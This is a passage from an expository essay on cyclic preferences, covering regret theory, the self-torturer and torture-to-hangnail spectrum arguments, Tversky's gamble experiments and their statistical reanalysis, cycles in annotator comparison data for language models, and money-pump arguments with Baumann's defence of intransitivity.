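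Someone who wins 100 dollars may feel worse if the ticket she turned down would have paid 300 dollars rather than 200. The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, among others, developed *regret theory* in the early 1980s. In this theory, people anticipate such feelings and take them into account when they choose. Here are three tickets that pay out on the same roll of a die.

| Roll | Ticket A | Ticket B | Ticket C |
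|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | $300 | $100 | $200 |
| 3 or 4 | $200 | $300 | $100 |
| 5 or 6 | $100 | $200 | $300 |

Each ticket has an equal chance of paying 100, 200 or 300 dollars, so someone who considers only prizes and probabilities is indifferent between them. Now suppose someone's regret grows with the square of the amount she missed, and her pleasure at having chosen well grows in the same way. If she takes A over B, she has a one-in-three chance of getting 200 dollars more than B would have paid and a two-in-three chance of getting 100 dollars less. Counting 100 dollars as one unit, she weighs $\tfrac13 \cdot 4$ against $\tfrac23 \cdot 1$ and prefers A. By the same calculation, she prefers B to C and C to A.

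The arithmetic is the same as for the squared differences between the flats, with rolls of the die in place of attributes. A's 300-dollar prize means more to her when the other ticket would have won her 100 dollars than when it would have won her 200. The cycle also depends on all the tickets using the same die. If each ticket had its own, she would be indifferent between the two tickets in every pair.

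### Changing the question

So far the agent has had the same considerations available for every pair, but in practice each pair may bring different ones to mind. When the traveller choosing between Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam compares Cardiff with Bangkok, she may think of the long flight to Bangkok and choose Cardiff. When she compares Bangkok with Amsterdam, she thinks of the weather and chooses Bangkok. Amsterdam and Cardiff are both close and rainy, so she thinks about museums and chooses Amsterdam.

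Stuart Armstrong would call each answer a partial preference, and all three can be right about what they concern. Tversky noted that most proposed explanations of cycles, including his own threshold rule, involve some such shift of attention between choices. We could test for one by asking the traveller to consider flights, weather and museums for every pair. If the cycle disappears, her shifting attention was probably the cause. But she could still end up with a cycle, like the flat-hunter, if she chooses by counting how many of the three considerations favour each option.

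### The self-torturer

In Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, published in 1990, a thousand small steps add up to a cycle. A woman wears a device that passes an electric current through her body, controlled by a dial that runs from 0 to 1,000. Once a week she may turn the dial up one notch and receive 10,000 dollars, but she can never turn it down. Quinn assumes that she cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so she always prefers the higher one with the extra money. But as White (2017) describes the case, at 1,000 she would be in so much pain that she would return all 10 million dollars to turn the device off.

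In *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005) argue that this description contradicts itself. Suppose she tries every setting in order and writes down how it feels. If no setting ever felt different from the one before, she would write "no discomfort" at 0, at 1, and so on up to 1,000, where she is supposed to be in agony. So at least one setting must feel different from the one before. She could still miss the difference when comparing two neighbouring settings from memory.

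They suggest that she think of each setting as giving her certain probabilities of discomfort. At setting 10 she might feel slight discomfort 18% of the time, and at setting 11, 19% of the time. If every notch added one percentage point, she would go up a hundred notches, and receive a million dollars, in getting from no discomfort to constant slight discomfort.

This does not get rid of the cycle. In a revised version of the puzzle by the philosopher Erik Carlson, the woman accepts that a notch may hurt slightly more but thinks that 10,000 dollars easily makes up for it. Voorhoeve and Binmore reply that she is using a threshold rule like the one Tversky described. She treats the two levels of pain as similar, ignores them, and decides on the money, so she never really asks whether the money is worth the extra pain. (The payments may have to grow for this to work, since 10,000 dollars might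 also seem negligible to someone who already has 9.9 million.)

To avoid the problem, she could compare each setting with 0 instead of with its neighbour. She might need a payment of 60,000 dollars to give up setting 11 and its money and stay at 0, but she might pay 50,000 dollars to avoid setting 749 and stay at 0. She would then rank setting 11 above setting 749. Any method that gives each setting a single number will produce a transitive ranking, so this result alone doesn't show that her original preferences were mistaken. Voorhoeve and Binmore therefore recommend that she repeat the exercise from other starting points and check the results against direct comparisons of settings that are far apart. They expect her to reach a consistent ranking after enough revision, but they do not show that everyone would.

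### From torture to a hangnail

Rachels and another philosopher, Larry Temkin, used long chains to challenge transitivity more radically. They asked which outcomes are better, all things considered, not only which ones people prefer. If "better than" can form a cycle, even someone who judged every pair correctly would have cyclic preferences.

In *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, Carlson quotes one of Rachels's examples. Outcome A is a year of excruciating agony, and B is 100 years of slightly less intense pain. C is 10,000 years of pain slightly less intense than B's, and so on until Z, which is $10^{50}$ years of mild pain. Each outcome seems worse than the one before it, because the pain lasts a hundred times longer and is only a little less intense, but A seems worse than Z.

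Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, sets out Temkin's version as a conflict between four claims:

- *Finite Spectrum*: A finite series of pain intensities leads from torture to a hangnail, and the difference between neighbouring intensities is only just perceptible.
- *Tradeoffs*: However long a pain lasts, some much longer pain of slightly lower intensity is worse.
- *Transitivity*: "Better than" is a transitive relation.
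- *No Hangnails for Torture*: No number of years with a hangnail is worse than two years of torture.

*Tradeoffs* implies that some longer pain at the next intensity down is worse than two years of torture, that a still longer pain one level below is worse than that, and so on until we reach a hangnail. By *Transitivity*, the hangnail episode is worse than the torture, which contradicts *No Hangnails for Torture*. At least one of the four claims must be false.

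Temkin thinks the other three claims give us strong reason to reject *Transitivity*. He also sees strong reason to accept it, and in his 2012 book he says he is not arguing for giving it up. He concludes that several beliefs many people hold deeply are incompatible, and that keeping transitivity would have significant drawbacks.

### Rejecting a step

Binmore and Voorhoeve (2003), in *Defending transitivity against Zeno's paradox*, object that the chain might never reach the hangnail. If the size of an acceptable step depends on the pain we start from, the steps could keep shrinking. If we started at intensity 10 and went down by 1, then $\tfrac12$, then $\tfrac14$, and so on, we would never get below 8. Carlson replies that we can fix the size of the step in advance without making the argument less plausible. He also doubts that people can distinguish infinitely many levels of pain. *Finite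 Spectrum* rules out endlessly shrinking steps by assumption.

One could instead deny *Tradeoffs* by holding that extra duration matters less and less. Suppose the badness of $d$ years of pain at intensity $i$ is

$$i \cdot \frac{d}{d+1}.$$

Ten years of pain at intensity 10 then has a badness of about 9.1, while pain at intensity 9 stays below 9 however long it lasts. The chain therefore stops at this step, because no duration at intensity 9 is worse than ten years at intensity 10. The ranking is transitive because every episode has a single badness value.

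Pummer finds this hard to believe, since a vastly longer pain seems vastly worse. He gives an example he credits to Caspar Hare. Suppose you will die at once if a coin lands heads, but suffer for a very long time before dying if it lands tails. You can have a candy bar before you die if it lands heads, but only if you accept many times more years of pain if it lands tails. On the formula above, a thousand years at intensity 10 has a badness of 9.99, and any number of extra years adds less than 0.01. If the candy bar is worth more than that, the formula implies that you should accept a million years of pain instead of a thousand.

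One can also deny *Tradeoffs* by saying that some slight difference in intensity outweighs any difference in duration. Pummer considers this a fanatical attitude to slight differences.

### Can we trust our intuitions about very long pains?

Other philosophers, including John Broome and Michael Huemer, doubt our intuitions about very large numbers. The universe is about $1.4 \times 10^{10}$ years old, and nobody can imagine mild pain that lasts $10^{40}$ times as long. If the intuition behind *No Hangnails for Torture* is unreliable, we can accept that enough years with a hangnail would be worse than two years of torture.

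Rachels appeals to the judgements of people who think vividly about both experiences. To them, a short period of agony seems worse than mild pain of any finite duration. This only partly answers the doubt, because someone can vividly imagine a hangnail without any grasp of how long $10^{50}$ years is.

Voorhoeve doubts the comparisons between neighbouring pains. In *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example*, he argues that similarity-based choice, together with research on how people evaluate painful episodes, can explain why our intuitions form a cycle. If two intensities seem similar, we may decide on duration alone, just as the self-torturer decides on money alone. Temkin rejects this explanation and the one about large numbers. The two explanations also imply that we should give up different intuitions, so showing that people are bad at comparing long pains would not be enough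 to tell us how to rank them.

### Vagueness

It is also possible that one of the steps fails but nobody can say which. *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?* (Thomas, 2021) compares spectrum arguments with the *sorites paradox*. In a line of 1,000 people, each a millimetre shorter than the one before, the first might be 2.5 metres tall and the last about 1.5 metres. The first person is tall and the last clearly is not, yet one millimetre never seems to make the difference between being tall and not being tall.

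Derek Parfit thought this comparison missed the point, because each step in a spectrum argument is supposed to make things better or worse, while each step in a sorites is supposed to make no difference. Thomas replies by inventing a relation in which one pleasure *outdoes* another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has more total intensity over time. This relation is transitive by definition.

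Suppose we repeatedly double the length of a short ecstatic pleasure, making it slightly less intense each time. Each new pleasure seems better than the previous one. But the last is barely noticeable, so it is never ecstatic and cannot be better than the first. The chain breaks at the step where the pleasure stops being ecstatic, but "ecstatic" is too vague to determine which step that is.

Suppose there are 100 acceptable places to draw the line. Each step is then true on at least 99 of them, which helps explain why it seems true, but the conclusion that the last pleasure is better than the first is false on all 100.

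Thomas does not claim that "better than" means the same as "outdoes". His example shows that vagueness can produce a spectrum argument even when every step looks like an improvement, but it leaves open whether the arguments about pain arise this way. The reply requires us to accept that some step is not true even though every step looks right, as anyone who explains the sorites paradox in the same way already does.

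### Does giving up transitivity help?

Pummer argues that rejecting *Transitivity* doesn't remove the problem. Some longer period of torture is surely worse than two years of torture. He then proposes that if some duration of pain at one intensity is worse than two years of torture, some longer duration at a slightly lower intensity is also worse than two years of torture. If we apply this principle at each step down the series, we conclude that enough years with a hangnail would be worse than two years of torture. The argument doesn't use *Transitivity* because every comparison is with the same two years of torture.

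Someone who believes in cycles can deny the new principle. She might say that duration decides between neighbouring pains, but intensity decides when we compare a mild pain with torture. But then there must be a just perceptible drop in intensity somewhere in the series that no extra time can make up for in the comparison with torture. The main reason to accept *Tradeoffs* was to avoid that kind of sensitivity to slight differences. She can add that the location of the drop is vague, but anyone who keeps *Transitivity* and rejects *Tradeoffs* can say the same.

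## Do people's choices really form cycles?

A rule that can lead to a cycle may rarely do so in practice, because the options have to be spaced in the right way. Tversky chose his options with this in mind, to find out whether he could reliably produce cyclic preferences and under what conditions. He was not trying to measure how often people have them. Psychologists still disagree about whether he succeeded.

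### Tversky's gambles

His first experiment used five gambles, each of which paid either one prize or nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble's card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. The black part grew by just 15 degrees from one gamble to the next. Tversky expected some people to ignore such a small difference and take the bigger prize, as in his threshold rule, but to notice the larger difference between a and e and choose e.

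In a preliminary session, eighteen Harvard undergraduates chose three times between each pair of neighbouring gambles and three times between a and e. Tversky kept the eight who preferred the bigger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but preferred e to a. In five weekly sessions, each of the eight then chose 20 times between every pair, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. Here are the results for three of them.

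| | a over b | b over c | c over d | d over e | e over a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | 75% | 85% | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| Participant 3 | 75% | 80% | 95% | 100% | 75% |
| Participant 8 | 60% | 65% | 60% | 40% | 15% |

Participants 1 and 3 usually chose the bigger prize at every step from a to e, but they also usually chose e over a. Participant 8 usually chose a over e and had no cycle. Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the direction Tversky had predicted, and he counted five of these violations as statistically significant. None of them seems to have noticed. When he explained transitivity to them, they were almost certain that their own preferences satisfied it. One participant said he used the threshold rule, but doubted that it could lead to a cycle.

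The number of people who showed the cyclic pattern depended on the spacing of the gambles. Tversky gave 36 other students three sets of gambles in a single session and applied the same screening test to each set. With the original gambles, 13 students showed the pattern, compared with 6 when he doubled the differences in the chance of winning and 8 when he cut the differences between prizes to 10 cents.

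In a second experiment, another 36 students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky kept 15 of the students and gave each a set of applicants spaced to suit the threshold that the student had seemed to use earlier. About 31% of the triples of applicants violated weak stochastic transitivity. But each student had answered each question only three times, and Tversky calculated that chance would have produced violations in about 20% of triples even if all the underlying choice probabilities had satisfied the condition.

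### A ranking that changes from day to day

Tversky defined a preference as whatever a person chooses more than half the time. In 2011, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, objected that someone can have cyclic majorities without ever having a cyclic preference. In their example, a student regularly asks his dissertation advisor to choose between two of three meeting places: the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). She chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each in 20 cases out of 30.

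She always picks whichever place is closer to where she is teaching. On Mondays she teaches next to A, and the places in order of distance are A, B, C. On Wednesdays she is next to B, and the order is B, C, A. On Fridays she is near C, and the order is C, A, B. Her ranking is transitive on each day, but the three rankings combine into a cycle, as the three voters' rankings did in Condorcet's example.

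We can still test whether a changing ranking could explain someone's choices. If every choice comes from some ranking, then, as with a group of people, the chances of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A add up to at most 2. They also add up to at least 1, because every ranking agrees with at least one of the three answers:

$$1 \le p_{AB} + p_{BC} + p_{CA} \le 2.$$

This is called the *triangle inequality*. Jim's advisor just satisfies it, with a total of exactly 2. Regenwetter and colleagues compare her with another student's advisor, who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and C over A 30%.

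| | A over B | B over C | C over A | Total | Do the majorities form a cycle? | Could a changing ranking explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jim's advisor | 67% | 67% | 67% | 200% | Yes | Yes |
| The other advisor | 90% | 90% | 30% | 210% | No | No |

So weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality can disagree in both directions. The three-option example fails both tests.

Rankings can also change because a person's impression of each option varies separately. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, explain why this cannot produce cyclic majorities in models like Thurstone's and Bradley-Terry. The noise is as likely to favour one option as the other, so the option with the higher score wins more than half the time. If the noise had a different distribution for each option, cycles would be possible.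 Their example is a well-known set of four dice:

- A has the faces 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0.
- B has 3 on every face.
- C has the faces 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2.
- D has the faces 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1.

Four dice can be numbered so that A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A, each two-thirds of the time. If someone's impressions of four options varied like rolls of these dice, she could rank the options at any given moment, but her usual choices within these pairs would form a cycle.

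Averaging over people can also hide cycles. If half of a group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the other half has the opposite preferences, every pair splits evenly and the group looks indifferent. Averaging can even create an order that was not there. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that averaging a language model's answers over twelve sets of questions could produce a neat ranking that matched none of the twelve.

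### Testing for a mixture of rankings

Regenwetter and colleagues reanalyzed Tversky's data to test whether each of his eight participants' choices could have come from a mixture of transitive rankings. With five options, this is possible exactly when every three of them satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that the choice percentages around any cycle of three total at most 200%. Six participants violated this condition, mostly by small amounts. Participant 1 chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and e over a 85%, for a total of 215%. With only 20 answers per pair, chance could easily produce violations as large as his even if he always chose from a transitive ranking ($p = 0.34$). Only participant 3, whose highest total was 235%, violated the condition significantly.

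Tversky's own test also used the wrong statistical distribution. Iverson and Falmagne showed in 1985 that, with the right one, only one of his violations of weak stochastic transitivity was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues counted at least 110 later studies that nevertheless cited Tversky as having shown violations of transitivity or of rational choice models.

They then repeated the experiment with 18 students, without screening them. The students chose between Tversky's gambles with the prizes converted to 2007 dollars, a second set of cash gambles with equal average payouts, and a third set with prizes such as film rentals and sandwiches. Each student answered every question 20 times. Only one student violated the triangle inequality significantly, in both cash sets, and nobody did in the third set. That is 2 significant results in 54 tests, and testing at the 5% level could produce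 two or three false alarms.

Regenwetter and colleagues checked whether their test could detect violations by simulating 1,000 people whose choice probabilities lay at random points outside the permitted region. The test detected 77% of them. This suggests that it can detect large violations, but it is weaker evidence that the test would detect people like participant 1, who are only just outside the region.

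Counting cycles directly would have been misleading. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between each pair of three options produces a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are cyclic. Of the 54 sets of results, two failed the test. Twelve of the sets that passed contained more cyclic triples than one of the two that failed, and 6 of those 12 fitted a mixture of rankings perfectly.

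### What the percentages leave out

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the evidence against transitivity was weak, but argued that the new test could not settle the matter either. Suppose someone answers the three questions about A, B and C once in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and in the other 34 she has the opposite cycle. She therefore chooses A over B, B over C and C over A 66% of the time each. The total is 198%, so she passes the test, although her answers form a cycle in every round. Her percentages are almost the same as those of Jim's advisor, who never has a cycle.

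To tell the two apart, we need to know which answers a person gave together. Tversky's surviving data don't include this, but the new data do. In 12 of the 20 repetitions, one student who had passed the test gave answers about four of the gambles that formed the same cycle. Birnbaum calculates that if each answer came independently from some ranking, the chance of a given four-gamble cycle would be at most 32% per repetition, so 12 or more out of 20 would be very unlikely ($p = 0.008$). But there are five ways to pick four gambles out of five, so he accepts that the result might be a coincidence.

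Birnbaum also doubts that the answers were independent. If they were, two repetitions close together should be no more alike than two far apart. But for 15 of the 18 students, repetitions were less alike the further apart they were, which suggests that preferences drifted during the experiment.

Regenwetter and colleagues conceded that a mixture of cyclic preferences might fit the same data. They preferred the simpler explanation because a model that allowed only transitive rankings fitted nearly everyone's choices.

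### Separating mistakes from preferences

Birnbaum's alternative is the *true-and-error model*. It assumes that a person has fixed preferences within a short session, whether transitive or not, and sometimes gives the wrong answer by mistake. The experimenter asks each question twice per session. If the chance of a mistake is $e$ each time, the two answers differ with probability

$$2e(1-e),$$

because exactly one of them must be wrong. If they differ 18% of the time, then $e$ is 10%.

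Suppose all three questions have this error rate. Someone who truly ranks A above B above C will choose A over B, B over C and C over A only if she gets the last answer wrong and the others right. The chance of this is $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 \approx 8\%$, and the chance that she does it both times in a session is less than 1%. Someone whose preferences really form that cycle will give all three cyclic answers both times about 53% of the time. We can therefore estimate how common cyclic preferences are by comparing how often each pattern of answers appears once and how often it appears twice.

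Allowing for mistakes changes the conclusion about the second advisor. In Birnbaum (2021), *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, the same percentages come from someone who always ranks the options A, B, C but gets the first two questions wrong 10% of the time and the third 30% of the time. Mistakes cannot explain the three-option example in the same way if they are equally likely whichever option the person really prefers and happen less than half the time. Such mistakes pull every percentage towards 50%, so the true percentages would have to be at least 90, 60 and 60, which still add up to more than 200.

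### How common are cycles?

Cycles seem to be rare with gambles like Tversky's. In one condition of the experiment in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007), 327 people chose between versions of his gambles with much larger prizes. Birnbaum reports an estimate that only 1% of them had truly cyclic preferences among the three gambles analysed. Of the 183 most consistent participants, 77% had the same transitive ranking and 9% had the reverse.

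Birnbaum suspects that Tversky found a few people with real cycles, but doubts that the threshold rule caused them. About 95% of people preferred a gamble with a 5% chance of $4.25 and otherwise $3.25 to one with a 5% chance of $7.25 and otherwise $1.25. When both chances rose to 95%, only 7% preferred the first gamble. Someone using the threshold rule should make the same choice both times, because the two gambles' probabilities are equal to each other in each case. Birnbaum thinks it more likely that the cycles arose because two nearly equal discs looked the same.

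*Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* (Ranyard, Montgomery and Konstantinidis, 2020) interprets the replications differently. It reviewed six of them and found that many individuals violated weak stochastic transitivity in the way the paper's model predicted. But as the example of Jim's advisor shows, such violations do not establish that anyone's preferences were cyclic when they chose.

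There is better evidence from a different set of gambles, which Butler and Pogrebna published in 2018. Each has three equally likely payouts in pounds, for example:

- X pays 15, 15 or 3.
- Y pays 10 whatever happens.
- Z pays 27, 5 or 5.

If the gambles are independent, X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, Y pays more than Z with probability 2/3, and Z pays more than X with probability 5/9. Someone who always chooses the likelier winner therefore chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, which is a cycle. Butler and Pogrebna gave 100 people 11 such triples and asked each question twice. Birnbaum reports that, after allowing for mistakes, about 11% of the preference patterns formed this cycle and about 18% formed the opposite one. So cycles were fairly common, but choosing the likelier winner cannot explain most of them.

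Birnbaum's 2021 study tested 22 people over 30 sessions each, asking every question twice per session. Seven (32%) showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time, and 14 changed their preferences during the study. The sample was small and the gambles were deliberately difficult, but these cycles are much harder to explain as mistakes or a changing ranking than Tversky's were. Wasson and colleagues write that human choice is transitive under suitable statistical models, which fairly summarizes the work on Tversky's gambles but not these later results.

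### Comparisons used to train language models

We can't use any of these figures to estimate how often cycles occur in the human comparisons that developers use to train language models. Tversky's eight participants had already passed a test for the pattern he was looking for, and his gambles, like Butler and Pogrebna's, were designed to produce cycles. Comparing two answers to a question about cooking or tax law is quite a different task, so a rate for annotators would have to come from their own data.

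Preference data from annotators often cannot reveal a cycle. If annotators see only two responses to each prompt, the comparison graph has no loops. If they rank several responses at once and the developer splits the ranking into pairs, those pairs are bound to be transitive. A cycle can appear only if annotators separately compare all the pairs among at least three responses to the same prompt. Even then, if different people judge different pairs, the cycle may reflect disagreement between them.

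A raw count of cycles would also include ordinary mistakes. Suppose all the annotators share one ranking of three responses and get each comparison wrong with probability $e$. Their answers form one of the two cycles with probability

$$(1-e)^2 e + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e).$$

If 10% of answers are wrong, 9% of triples look cyclic, and if 25% are wrong, almost 19% do. If someone found cycles in 15% of triples, an error rate of about 18% could explain all of them. To estimate how many reflect real preferences, the developer would have to ask the same annotator to make the same three comparisons at least twice.

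## Is it irrational to have cyclic preferences?

Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and this isn't due to a mistake or a change of mood. The best-known argument that her preferences are irrational is the *money pump*, in which a trader uses the cycle to get her to pay for a series of trades that leaves her with what she started with. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published an early example in 1955, and later versions are harder to avoid.

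### How the pump works

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a professor and a corrupt dean in 1955. The dean has three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at 5,000 dollars a year, B is an associate professorship at 5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at 6,000. The professor will give up 500 dollars to move up one rank, so she prefers A to B and B to C. But she thinks 1,000 dollars is too much to give up to move up two ranks, so she prefers C to A.

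She already has A, and the dean wants a bribe of 20 dollars for each exchange.

| Trade | She gives up | She gets | Total paid (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | 20 |
| 2 | C | B | 40 |
| 3 | B | A | 60 |

After three trades, each of which she wanted, she has her original contract and 60 dollars less, and the dean then offers her C again.

To conclude that her preferences are irrational, we need several assumptions:

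- If she prefers one option to another, there is some amount, perhaps tiny, that she would pay to get it.
- Her preferences stay the same throughout.
- What she has already traded or paid doesn't affect how she ranks the options that are left.
- She treats each offer as if it were the last.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- Preferences are irrational if they would force her to do this in any possible situation, however unlikely.

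Few people will meet such a dean, but Gustafsson thinks this doesn't matter, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on which situations she happens to face. It is much easier to object that a sensible person would look ahead.

### The reply from foresight

Suppose the professor knows about all three offers in advance. (If she didn't, the dean could exploit her ignorance, and we would learn little about her preferences.) She can then refuse every offer, or do slightly better by using *backward induction*, which means predicting her last choice first and working back.

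At the third offer, she would swap B for A. So if she accepted the second offer, she would end up with A and be 60 dollars poorer, whereas if she refused it, she would keep C, having paid 20 dollars. She prefers C, so she would refuse. The first offer is therefore a chance to buy C for 20 dollars. She accepts it and stops there, with a contract she prefers to the one she had.

In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Wlodek Rabinowicz designed a pump that works on people who reason this way. The dean still makes three offers, but if she refuses one, he repeats it. In a simplified version, he charges 20 dollars to exchange B for A, and the other exchanges are free. At the last stage she will accept whatever he offers, because it is always something she prefers to what she has.

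If she takes C at the first stage, she can swap it for B at the second and end up with A less 20 dollars, or keep C and end up with B. Since she would pay 20 dollars to have A instead of B, she would swap. If she keeps A at the first stage, she can swap it for C at the second and end up with B, or keep A again and end up with C. She would swap here too. Her first choice is therefore between A less 20 dollars and B. She takes C and makes all three trades, although she knows she will end up with A less 20 dollars.

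This reasoning is flawed because the professor assumes that she would choose rationally after refusing the first offer. By her own reasoning, refusing would be irrational, and someone who has just made one irrational choice may well make another. Gustafsson shows that if the professor expects to make certain mistakes of this kind, she should refuse the first offer, and the pump fails.

### Paying first

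*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids this problem by reversing the order of the offers. The professor starts with A, and the dealing ends as soon as she accepts an offer.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She keeps A and pays 20 dollars | She gets offer 2 |
| 2 | She swaps A for B, free | She gets offer 3 |
| 3 | She swaps A for C, free | She keeps A, free |

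She knows that she would accept the third offer, because she prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. This makes the first offer a choice between A less 20 dollars and B, and she pays the 20 dollars, even though she could keep A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

This time she doesn't have to assume that she would stay rational after a mistake. Suppose it were rational to refuse the first offer. Then she would still be rational at the second. If it were rational to refuse that one too, she would still be rational at the third and would take C. But she prefers B to C, so it can't be rational to refuse the second offer, and she would take B. Since she prefers A less 20 dollars to B, it can't be rational to refuse the first offer either.

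The amount can be much larger. Suppose she would pay one cent more to move to an option she prefers, no matter how much she is already paying. The dean could prepare a series of offers in which each costs a cent less than the one before. The first is A for 1,000,000.02 dollars, and the last three are A for 3 cents, B for 2 cents and C for 1 cent. By the same reasoning, she should accept the first offer and pay over a million dollars to keep A. The argument is theoretical, since the series has about a hundred million offers.

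Tom Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* answers the foresight reply without backward induction. It uses the principle that one should not choose an option that is sure to turn out worse. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz do not find this approach quite satisfactory.

### Can she stick to a plan?

The professor could escape the redesigned pump by deciding at the start to refuse all three offers, and then doing so. But at the third offer, she would have to keep A even though she prefers C.

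Gustafsson argues that this resolve doesn't show that her cyclic preferences are rational, however it is explained. If her preferences already include everything she cares about, she chooses against them by keeping A. If making the plan changed her preferences, it worked only because they stopped being cyclic. If making the plan left her unable to accept C, she must have had a way of binding herself, which wasn't among the options she was given. She might instead value keeping to her plans for its own sake. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because at the third offer her reasons for making the plan no longer apply.

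Many people would disagree with him about the value of keeping to a plan. Rabinowicz accepted that nobody can exploit a resolute person, but argued that rationality doesn't require resoluteness, because rationality may apply to each action separately. He also questioned whether being exploitable proves someone irrational. If rationality merely permits resoluteness, cyclic preferences don't force the professor to pay.

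The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that Gustafsson seems to rely on people who have no memory. This is a fair objection to the original pump, where the professor considers each offer in isolation. In the redesigned pump, she considers the whole series before choosing and can remember every offer she has refused. The remaining assumption is that her memories should not change how she ranks A and C.

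Gustafsson also grants that paying the first 20 dollars is rational, given her preferences. He objects to the preferences themselves, because they prevent her from keeping A for free. Refusing the first offer wouldn't let her keep A, because she knows she would then swap it for B.

Another objection is that money pumps prove too much, because an endless series of offers can also make someone with ordinary preferences lose money. Suppose a trader offers someone a little more money at each step, but if she never stops accepting, she must give it all back and pay a fee. Each offer looks worth taking. Gustafsson replies that she cannot be rationally required to accept them all, because if she expected to do so, she would refuse the first. Still, wherever she stops, she could have gained more by stopping later. He therefore has to treat paying for what one could have kept as a sign of irrationality,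 but not passing up a sure gain.

### When every option is worse than another

The forum post *a confusion about preference orderings* points out that an agent with cyclic preferences who plans ahead can see that the dean's trades end badly, but it is unclear what the agent should try to achieve instead. The post suggests that this problem may be a better reason to avoid cycles than the risk of losing money.

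Suppose the dean offers the professor all three contracts and lets her take one for free. She prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B. One natural rule is that she may choose an option only if she prefers no other available option to it. This rule forbids all three. The argument needs no exploiter, no payments and no assumptions about later choices.

The economist Gordon Tullock went further in 1964 and argued that cyclic preferences are impossible. He reasoned that a person offered all three options must prefer one of them, say A, which contradicts her preference for C over A. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, replies that preference relates two options at a time, so we can't assume that she has a separate preference among three. If her pairwise preferences leave no best option, she can just pick one, and picking A doesn't mean she prefers it to C.

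Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, finds a gap in a similar argument that Gustafsson published in 2013. Gustafsson assumes that someone's preferences between pairs determine her preferences among all three options. Without that assumption, we can't conclude that her choice from the full set must be unstable.

Under a weaker rule, the professor rules out an option only if she prefers some alternative both to it and to everything it beats. She can't use C to rule out A, for instance, because she prefers A to B but doesn't prefer C to B. B and C survive for the same reason. But she can rule out A less 20 dollars, because she prefers A both to it and to B. She can therefore use her preferences to avoid wasting money, but not to choose a contract. She would have to do that some other way, perhaps by a lottery.

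### Baumann's defence

Baumann doesn't think cyclic preferences need an excuse. His example is Fred, who can buy a slice of pizza for 2 dollars, a plate of spaghetti for 4 or a saltimbocca (a veal dish) for 6. Fred likes the more expensive meals better. He hardly cares about a difference of 2 dollars, but he does care about a difference of 4. Baumann gives these numbers for how much Fred would gain or lose by switching.

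| Switch | Taste | Money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza to spaghetti | 0.3 | −0.001 | 0.299 |
| Spaghetti to saltimbocca | 0.3 | −0.001 | 0.299 |
| Saltimbocca to pizza | −0.6 | 0.799 | 0.199 |

Every switch is an improvement, so Fred's preferences form a cycle. The taste column adds up to zero, so the whole inconsistency comes from how he weighs money. In Tversky's terms, his weights are not proportional to the differences in money.

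Baumann argues that such weights need not be a mistake. It isn't irrational to care about both taste and money, or to care more than twice as much about 4 dollars as about 2, and Baumann sees no reason why the combination should be irrational. Calling Fred irrational because his preferences aren't transitive would assume what critics are trying to prove. But Baumann does think that someone who judged fruit only by taste would be irrational to prefer a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach and a peach to a banana, because nothing would explain that cycle.

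Baumann argues that value is *essentially comparative*. On this view, we can ask how much Fred wants pizza instead of spaghetti, but there is no further fact about how much he wants pizza by itself. So Fred could not follow the advice a critic might give, which is to rule out a cycle by working out what each meal is worth to him on its own and comparing those values.

Even if value is comparative, that only makes cycles possible. We can measure height only relative to something else, such as sea level, yet nobody can walk uphill all the way round a circular path. Baumann still has to explain why value should behave differently from height. His best evidence is the long series of coffee cups, since no utility function can represent the drinker's preferences.

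He also gives several replies to the money pump. One is that a rational person would stop trading once she saw what was happening, but this doesn't answer the redesigned pump, where she sees what will happen from the start and pays anyway. Another is that the pump assumes people can always avoid cyclic preferences, which is the point in dispute. If they can't, the pump shows at most that some irrationality is unavoidable and blameless.

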